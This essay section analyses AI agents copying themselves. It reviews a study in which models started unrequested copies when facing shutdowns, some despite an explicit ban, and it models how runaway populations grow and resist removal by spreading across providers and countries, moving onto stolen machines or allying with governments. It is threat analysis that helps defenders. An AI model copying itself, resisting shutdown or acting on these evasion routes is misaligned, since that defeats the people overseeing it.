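The AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, looked for such attempts in situations where copying would be useful but nobody had asked for it. They put each agent in charge of a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose software can start and stop many instances of a program. They tested 21 models, running each one ten times in each of two situations.

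In the first scenario, a surge of requests overloaded the service, and three instances were enough to handle it. In the second, an automatic process kept shutting down the agent's instances to save resources. The agent's "primary mission" was to keep the service available, and it could succeed only by creating a separate group of instances that the process would not touch.

| Model | Overload: started a copy | Overload: made too many | Shutdowns: started a copy | Shutdowns: made too many |
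|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 30% | 100% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the study, 18 of the 21 models started at least one copy under overload, and 18 did when facing shutdowns. Fewer made more copies than they needed, which 14 did at least once under overload and 11 did when facing shutdowns. Air and colleagues summarise the study as finding that over half of the models attempted to replicate, but "over half" refers to the models that made more copies than they needed.

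These high rates are weak evidence that the agents wanted to survive. Starting more instances is the normal way to deal with an overloaded service, and in the second situation an agent could hardly obey its instructions without doing so. Researchers could test this by asking agents to protect another program's service in the same conditions. If the agents made just as many copies of that program, obedience would explain the result better than self-preservation.

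Some of the excess came from confusion. In one run that Liu and colleagues describe, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a new group of three instances, but because the old group was still shrinking, it treated the problem as unsolved and set up another. Most models also planned badly. Only seven of the 21 ever moved the service out of reach of the shutdowns, and the best did so in 70% of trials. Others kept adding instances to the group that was being shut down, much as a worm keeps using a closed route.

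Zhang and colleagues also told four of the models that they must not use or interfere with the cluster's resources. Under overload, the share of trials in which o4-mini started a copy fell from 90% to 20%. It rose to 30%, a difference of only one trial, when the researchers added that failure would lead to the agent's shutdown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying entirely. The researchers write that the Claude models obeyed the ban, but in their results table Claude Sonnet 4 started copies in every trial.

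With ten trials, an observed rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%. The measure of excess copying is also unclear. Liu and colleagues show Qwen2.5-72B repeatedly asking for nine instances during the shutdowns, yet they report its rate of excess copying as 0%. The agents also already had permission to run commands on the cluster, so they didn't have to break in anywhere or pay for anything.

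The shutdown test figures in Liu and colleagues' 2026 report are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, who work at the same laboratory. The two publications therefore count as one study, although Liu and colleagues present the test as a new experiment. The models tested date from 2024 to mid-2025, so the results don't show how the models of late 2026, which plan better, would behave.

### What defenders can prepare

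People can prepare for an outbreak before it begins, unlike Tasmanian devils, which can't agree to stop the biting that spreads tumours among them. People can patch their machines, use AI to search for weaknesses before an attacker does, and divide up their networks. In the Toronto experiment, every machine could reach every other, which *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* calls a worst case. If the researchers had divided the network into three equal parts with no connections between them, a worm that started in one part could have reached only 11 of the 33 machines.

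Governments can decide in advance who will do what. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to know who was responsible for the attack, so they could shape an international response. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so a plan that can't start until investigators identify the source may start too late.

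California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already require developers to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of their systems (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). Those duties fall on developers, but a copy that carries its own weights may be running on a machine whose owner has made no preparations.

### Who plans faster

Defenders can take years to prepare for an outbreak, but may have only hours to respond once it starts. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion, long enough for more than 260 attempts at the pace of Palisade's chain. An agent can also revise its plan within minutes, while a company or government may need meetings and legal advice first. But quick or clever planning doesn't shorten the other steps, such as the ten days a copy might need to earn the money for its successor.

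The race is closest when somebody publishes a new flaw. Suppose a worm starts using the flaw three days later, and each copy makes a new one every four days, roughly as in Toronto. Each of the first copies has time to make nearly seven more if owners take 30 days to install the patch, but only one if they install it within a week. Many organisations would have to patch much faster than they do now to meet that deadline. WannaCry spread widely through a flaw even though a patch had been available for months.

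### Whether restraint in most agents is enough

Restraint affects R differently depending on whether copies inherit it. Suppose R would be 1.5 if no agent refused to copy itself. If every agent refuses half of its opportunities at random, R falls to 0.75 and the population dies out. But if half of the original agents always refuse, while the other half and their descendants never do, R in the second group is still 1.5. The population then takes less than two generations longer to reach any given size than it would if no agent refused.

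Real refusals are probably somewhere in between, because they depend partly on the prompt, which a copy inherits. Selection would therefore favour lineages whose prompts produced few refusals.

How much restraint helps also depends on how many agents lack it. If 990 of 1,000 escaped agents never copy themselves, the other ten take about eleven generations longer to reach a given population than all 1,000 would if none held back. That gives defenders an extra ten hours if a generation takes 54 minutes, or nearly four months if it takes ten days. Chance could easily wipe out one agent's line of copies, but it is very unlikely to wipe out all ten.

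Besides refusing, restrained agents could act against runaway copies, for example by reporting them or taking their customers. Salib suggests that AIs afraid of being replaced might cooperate to stop anyone from building better ones, even by sabotaging human researchers' work. The same fear could lead restrained agents to act against copies whose goals had changed. That would help people control an outbreak, but only if the agents didn't also treat the people trying to retrain them as a threat.

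## Whether the differences make a runaway less likely or harder to stop

Scarce compute, chokepoints, watchful providers and restrained agents can all stop a population of copies from growing, but they don't necessarily help people remove one that has grown anyway. The chance of take-off is the probability that an escaped agent founds a population too large for bad luck to wipe out. The difficulty of removal is how much people must spend, and how much harm they must accept, to get rid of every copy.

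A replicator can be unlikely to run away but hard to stop once it does, or the reverse. Most rabbit introductions in Australia failed, but nobody has managed to remove the population that became established. WannaCry spread widely within days, yet registering one domain largely halted its first version.

### Four kinds of population

Most of the populations discussed so far are copies that have escaped from their developers. Copies could also run without permission inside a developer's own data centres. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* proposes classifying possible AI catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment of any kind, including this one. The last two rows of the table are judgements, not measurements.

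| | File-only copies on paid accounts | Weight-carrying copies on rented machines | Weight-carrying copies on stolen machines | Unauthorised copies inside a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Each copy must cover its model fees | Each copy must pay for a GPU around the clock | No rent, but few reachable machines have a suitable GPU | Plenty of GPUs, and the developer pays |
| Chokepoints | Model provider, host and payment service | Host and payment service | None that all copies share | The developer controls every machine |
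| Observability | The provider can read every call | The host sees an account and a processor load | Depends on each machine's owner | Extensive records, with gaps in monitoring |
| What foresight adds | Switching providers | Spreading across hosts and countries | Using many kinds of weakness | Interfering with the monitoring itself |
| Chance of take-off | Low, but rising with what agents can earn | Lower, because the fixed costs are higher | Low while suitable GPUs are rare | Plausible for a small group, low for a large one |
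| Cost of removal | Low | Moderate | High | Low if the developer notices early, possibly extreme if it doesn't |

The differences from older replicators mostly help defenders when an agent's copies exist only as files. When copies run on stolen machines, the scarcity of suitable hardware is the only barrier that still limits their spread much, and it would weaken considerably if a good enough model could run on ordinary gaming graphics cards.

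File-only agents, which rely on a provider's model, can switch to open models running on GPUs. A population could therefore grow in the form that is easy to start, then switch to the one that is hard to remove. Providers have the most influence before that switch, while the copies still need them.

Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* argues that unmonitored copies inside a developer could be substantially worse than escaped ones, because they could use far more compute and, with enough access, tamper with the company's training runs and safety research. The essay's example of a large share is 25% of a company's compute. For OpenAI in December 2025, that would be about 425,000 H100s, enough to run more than 200,000 copies of Qwen3.5-122B. An escaped population would have to pay over $9 billion a year to rent that much.

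According to the essay, a deployment of this size is most plausible once AI systems do most AI research themselves, because people would then know less about what the company's computers were doing. The essay describes its feasibility as quite unclear even then.

### Bad luck and correlated removal

A line that starts with one copy dies out only if the lines of all its offspring die out too. Let q be the probability that this happens. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution with average R, then:

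q = e^(−R × (1 − q))

The number of new copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution if copies reproduce at a steady rate and all last equally long. If defenders instead find copies at random times, some copies disappear before they reproduce and others make many new ones. The average, R, can be the same, but the chance of extinction rises to 1/R.

| R | Chance that one copy's line dies out, equal lifespans | Chance that one copy's line dies out, random lifespans |
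|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 82% | 91% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 6% | 33% |

A runaway is most likely to die out by chance at the start, when there are few copies. At R = 1.5 with equal lifespans, about 95% of the lines that ever die out do so within five generations. A population of a thousand copies is very unlikely to die out by chance, as long as removing one copy doesn't make defenders more likely to remove others.

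In correlated removal, one action ends many copies at once. A model provider, for example, might recognise a pattern that all the copies share and close every account that shows it. If, for illustration, there is a 10% chance each week of an action that ends every copy, the population has about a 0.4% chance (0.9^52) of surviving a year, whether it has ten copies or ten million. If each of a thousand copies instead had an independent 90% chance of removal in a given week, the chance of losing all of them that week would be less than one in 10^45.

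A single copy beyond the action's reach would raise the population's chance of surviving the year from 0.4% to at least 58%. This assumes that the copy carries its own weights on a machine no provider controls, and that its descendants stay on such machines with an R of 1.5 and equal lifespans, which gives its line a 58% chance of never dying out. With ten such copies, survival is almost certain. If the action removed everything else, one surviving copy would have an average of about 1,000 living descendants after 17 generations. That would take about 15 hours at the pace of Palisade's chain across four machines, or nearly six months for copies that need ten days to save for a successor.

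Runaway agents can also survive when every copy could be removed by someone, if the people able to remove them don't act together. Suppose each provider has an independent 10% chance every week of removing all its runaway accounts, and copies elsewhere replace them by the following week. The population then ends only if every provider succeeds in the same week.

| Providers the copies use | Weekly chance that all succeed | Chance that the population survives a year |
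|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1% | 59% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 95% |

If three providers shared their findings and acted on the same day, they would be back in the first row. National borders make such coordination harder. The Decoder reports that Palisade's researchers expect a "jurisdictional nightmare" for anyone trying to shut down an agent that has copied itself into several countries.

The 0.4% also assumes that the chance of success each week doesn't depend on earlier failures, but an action that fails once may keep failing for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no action could reach every copy, and otherwise a 20% chance of success each week. The chance of success in the first week is still 10%, but the population has about a 50% chance of surviving the year.

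### The filtering argument

Barriers that stop most escaped agents may let through the most capable ones. In an invented example, 10,000 agents escape in a year, and 100 of them are unusually capable. Each runaway started by an ordinary agent does $1 million of damage, and each one started by an unusually capable agent does $1 billion. Barriers cut an ordinary agent's chance of starting a runaway from 10% to 0.1%, but an unusually capable agent's only from 50% to 20%.

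| | Without barriers | With barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Runaways founded by ordinary agents | 990 | about 10 |
| Runaways founded by able agents | 50 | 20 |
| Share founded by able agents | 5% | 67% |
| Average damage per runaway | $49 million | $667 million |
| Total damage | $51 billion | $20 billion |

With the barriers in place, there are fewer runaways, but the average one is almost 14 times as harmful. The barriers still prevent 30 of the 50 worst runaways and reduce total damage by about 60%. The argument that fewer runaways can mean worse ones is therefore a reason to prepare for capable runaways, but a weak reason to remove barriers.

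The objection would be stronger if defenders learned from minor runaways. People who had dealt with a thousand small outbreaks might have better monitoring, well-practised procedures and the political support to use them. In the example, barriers would do more harm than good only if losing that practice made each able runaway more than two and a half times as damaging. Exercises could provide some of the practice without the damage.

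How much a barrier selects for agents that are hard to remove also depends on what gets them past it. The need to earn rent favours agents that are good at making money, a skill that would also help them replace a closed account. A shortage of GPUs might instead favour agents that happened to escape near a research cluster, and these would be no harder to remove than others in the same place.

Efforts to remove a population also tend to leave behind the individuals that are hardest to remove. Hunters took 12 years to eliminate feral goats from Raoul Island in New Zealand, and the survivors of each annual cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs, according to Bomford and O'Brien's *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*.

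### The conditions for eradication

Bomford and O'Brien, two Australian government scientists, published six conditions in 1995 for deciding whether to eradicate a pest or settle for keeping its numbers down. By eradication they mean the complete and permanent removal of all wild populations from a defined area by a fixed date. Three of the conditions are essential:

1. Removal outpaces growth at every population density.
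2. No new animals arrive.
3. Every animal that can reproduce is at risk.

The other three determine whether eradication is the better choice:

4. People can detect the animals when few are left.
5. The benefits justify the cost, compared with continuing control.
6. Society and the law support the campaign.

Survivors often do better once there are fewer of them, which makes the first condition harder to meet. The goats left on Raoul Island had more food and doubled their birth rate, so hunters had to remove twice the proportion each year. Runaway copies could rebound in the same way. In the earlier example of a market worth $10,000 an hour, about 5,400 copies share the work and R is 1. If defenders remove half of them, each remaining copy earns twice as much and R rises to more than 6. To keep the population shrinking, defenders would have to cut the average copy's life from 30 days to less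 than five.

The last animals in an eradication take the most work to find. Bomford and O'Brien report that hunters needed 1,000 working days to remove the final goat from Raoul Island, which covers less than 30 square kilometres. A model provider has an advantage because it can search all its accounts automatically. On stolen machines, each owner has to be willing to look.

Preventing new arrivals is probably impossible worldwide. Hunters have apparently released goats in Australia so they could hunt them, and California's list of successful insect eradications includes one species of fruit fly 15 times. Anyone who has an open model and a saved set of agent files could likewise restart a population. New models that can replicate will also keep appearing. Air and colleagues note that OpenAI's safety framework no longer makes releases depend on this ability, and that Anthropic has dropped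 it from the thresholds for one level of its safeguards. A single cloud company is better able to prevent new arrivals on its own machines, because it decides who may use them.

Putting every copy of an agent at risk would require combining several methods. A combination of trapping, poison and trained dogs removed all the possums from Kapiti Island, also in New Zealand. Cooperative providers can close the accounts that run some copies, and patches and police seizures can reach some of the others. But a copy on a machine in a country that refuses to help may be out of reach of all these methods.

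A small number of copies could be hard to detect. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, network scanning and unusual GPU use as possible signs, but the transfers and the GPU use are routine at companies that work with AI. Goat hunters solved a similar problem with radio-collared "Judas goats", which join the remaining wild goats and reveal where they are. Investigators might watch a captured copy to see which others it contacts. That would work only if the copies communicated, and the goat method has a similar limit, since it fails with less sociable animals such as feral pigs.

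Continuing control often makes more economic sense than eradication, and banks already deal with fraud this way. In one Australian reserve, the initial fox baiting cost $18,000, and keeping new foxes out cost about $16,000 a year. Eradication can also harm bystanders. Trappers who eliminated muskrats from Britain caught seven other animals, including otters, for every muskrat. However, Bomford and O'Brien discount future benefits, so damage decades away counts for little. Discounting is reasonable for rabbits, which do much the same harm each year, but less so for agents whose abilities might improve quickly.

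The public may not support eradication either. When the US Navy began shooting feral goats from helicopters on an island off California, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued, and the Navy had to switch to non-lethal methods, which didn't work. People who had grown attached to a persona, or who earned money from runaway agents, might similarly object to shutting them down. Defenders would also need legal authority to act on other people's computers.

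A group of file-only copies at one provider could meet all six conditions, but a population on stolen machines around the world would almost certainly fail the second and third. Bomford and O'Brien drew a similar contrast between islands, where many eradications had succeeded, and continents, where nobody had yet eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate. More recently, the New Zealand Department of Conservation's *Quantitative decision support for eradication* says that new technologies are making eradication feasible on larger islands and in mainland areas.

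A fast response matters because a new population occupies a small area. Since the July attack, Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. How far a species travels may matter more than how fast it breeds. Britain eradicated muskrats and coypus, which breed fast but stay close to home, and failed with mink, which breed more slowly but travel farther. This suggests that the number of separate companies and countries in which copies of an agent run could be a better warning sign than the number of copies.

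Bomford and O'Brien also quote another researcher's warning that "an operation that kills 99% of the population is a failure" if the aim is eradication. At R = 1.5, a population of agents would recover from such a loss in eleven to twelve generations.

### RAND's assessment of global options

If a population of AI agents spread worldwide and threatened human survival, governments might consider measures too extreme to use against ordinary malware. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

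One way to stop runaway AI agents would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion would strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. A building with metal siding and no windows can weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres may offer similar protection. The attack could also cripple power grids that people need, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike.

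Another option is to shut down the Internet. The United States might do this through the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run the system's central servers are based there. But other servers keep temporary copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the names. Blocking the routes between networks would require control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of which are probably outside the United States. Cutting every physical connection is not feasible. Vermeer points out that a shutdown would at best contain a rogue AI, and that people would have to remove it without using the Internet to coordinate. Copies that carry only the agent's files, without the model's weights, would stop until the connection returned, while copies that carry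 the weights would keep running but could not reach one another or new targets.

The last option is to release specialised AI tools. One proposed tool would copy itself across computers to use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, and another would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer considers such tools more promising than the other options, but highly speculative. The first tool would itself be a deliberately released replicator, and people might lose control of either one. The second tool's makers could give it whole data centres, an important advantage over a rogue AI that had to gather compute from scattered machines.

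Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, which makes prevention more important, and that countries should plan together before a crisis. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. It therefore shows that a last-minute global remedy is unlikely to work, but not that removal would be impossible. Plans would also have to allow for confusion at the start. In RAND's cyberattack exercise, participants didn't learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until about a week into the scenario.

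### From persistence to dominance

These extreme measures would not make sense against a population that merely persisted by running scams. A population would become dominant only if removing it required more than people would accept, and it would have difficulty acquiring enough compute to reach that point. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario on the AI Alignment Forum, describes about 100,000 self-replicating AIs by November 2026. If each ran Qwen3.5-122B on its own rented hardware, together they would need 200,000 H100s, about 12% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and the rent would be at least $4.4 billion a year. METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication considers populations that do the work of millions of people, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. A million copies with two H100s each would need more compute than OpenAI used at the end of 2025, though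 several agents can share one set of GPUs.

More efficient models would let a population of agents do more with the same GPUs, but companies and governments could use those models too, and on far more hardware. Redwood Research expects escaped copies to fall behind for this reason.

Escaped copies could overcome a shortage of compute by finding a powerful partner. Redwood Research suggests that an AI might ally itself with a government that has plenty of compute but couldn't steal the model. The copies would then have legal protection as well as hardware, and removing them could mean confronting that government.

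Runaway agents could also become too useful to remove. Bomford and O'Brien note that Australia exports the meat of feral pigs, and that people who profit from a pest may expect compensation if the government eradicates it. If runaway agents did bookkeeping or ran websites for thousands of businesses, those customers would similarly want to keep them. The cost of removal would then rise even if the number of copies didn't. Defenders could limit this by offering the same services through authorised agents before businesses came to depend on the runaway ones.

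A population of escaped AI copies can do serious harm without becoming dominant. Redwood Research warns that such copies might make it unworkable for AI developers to pause or slow down. A population with 1% of the world's compute couldn't keep up with companies that had most of the rest, but it could narrow the gap if they stopped to make their systems safer.
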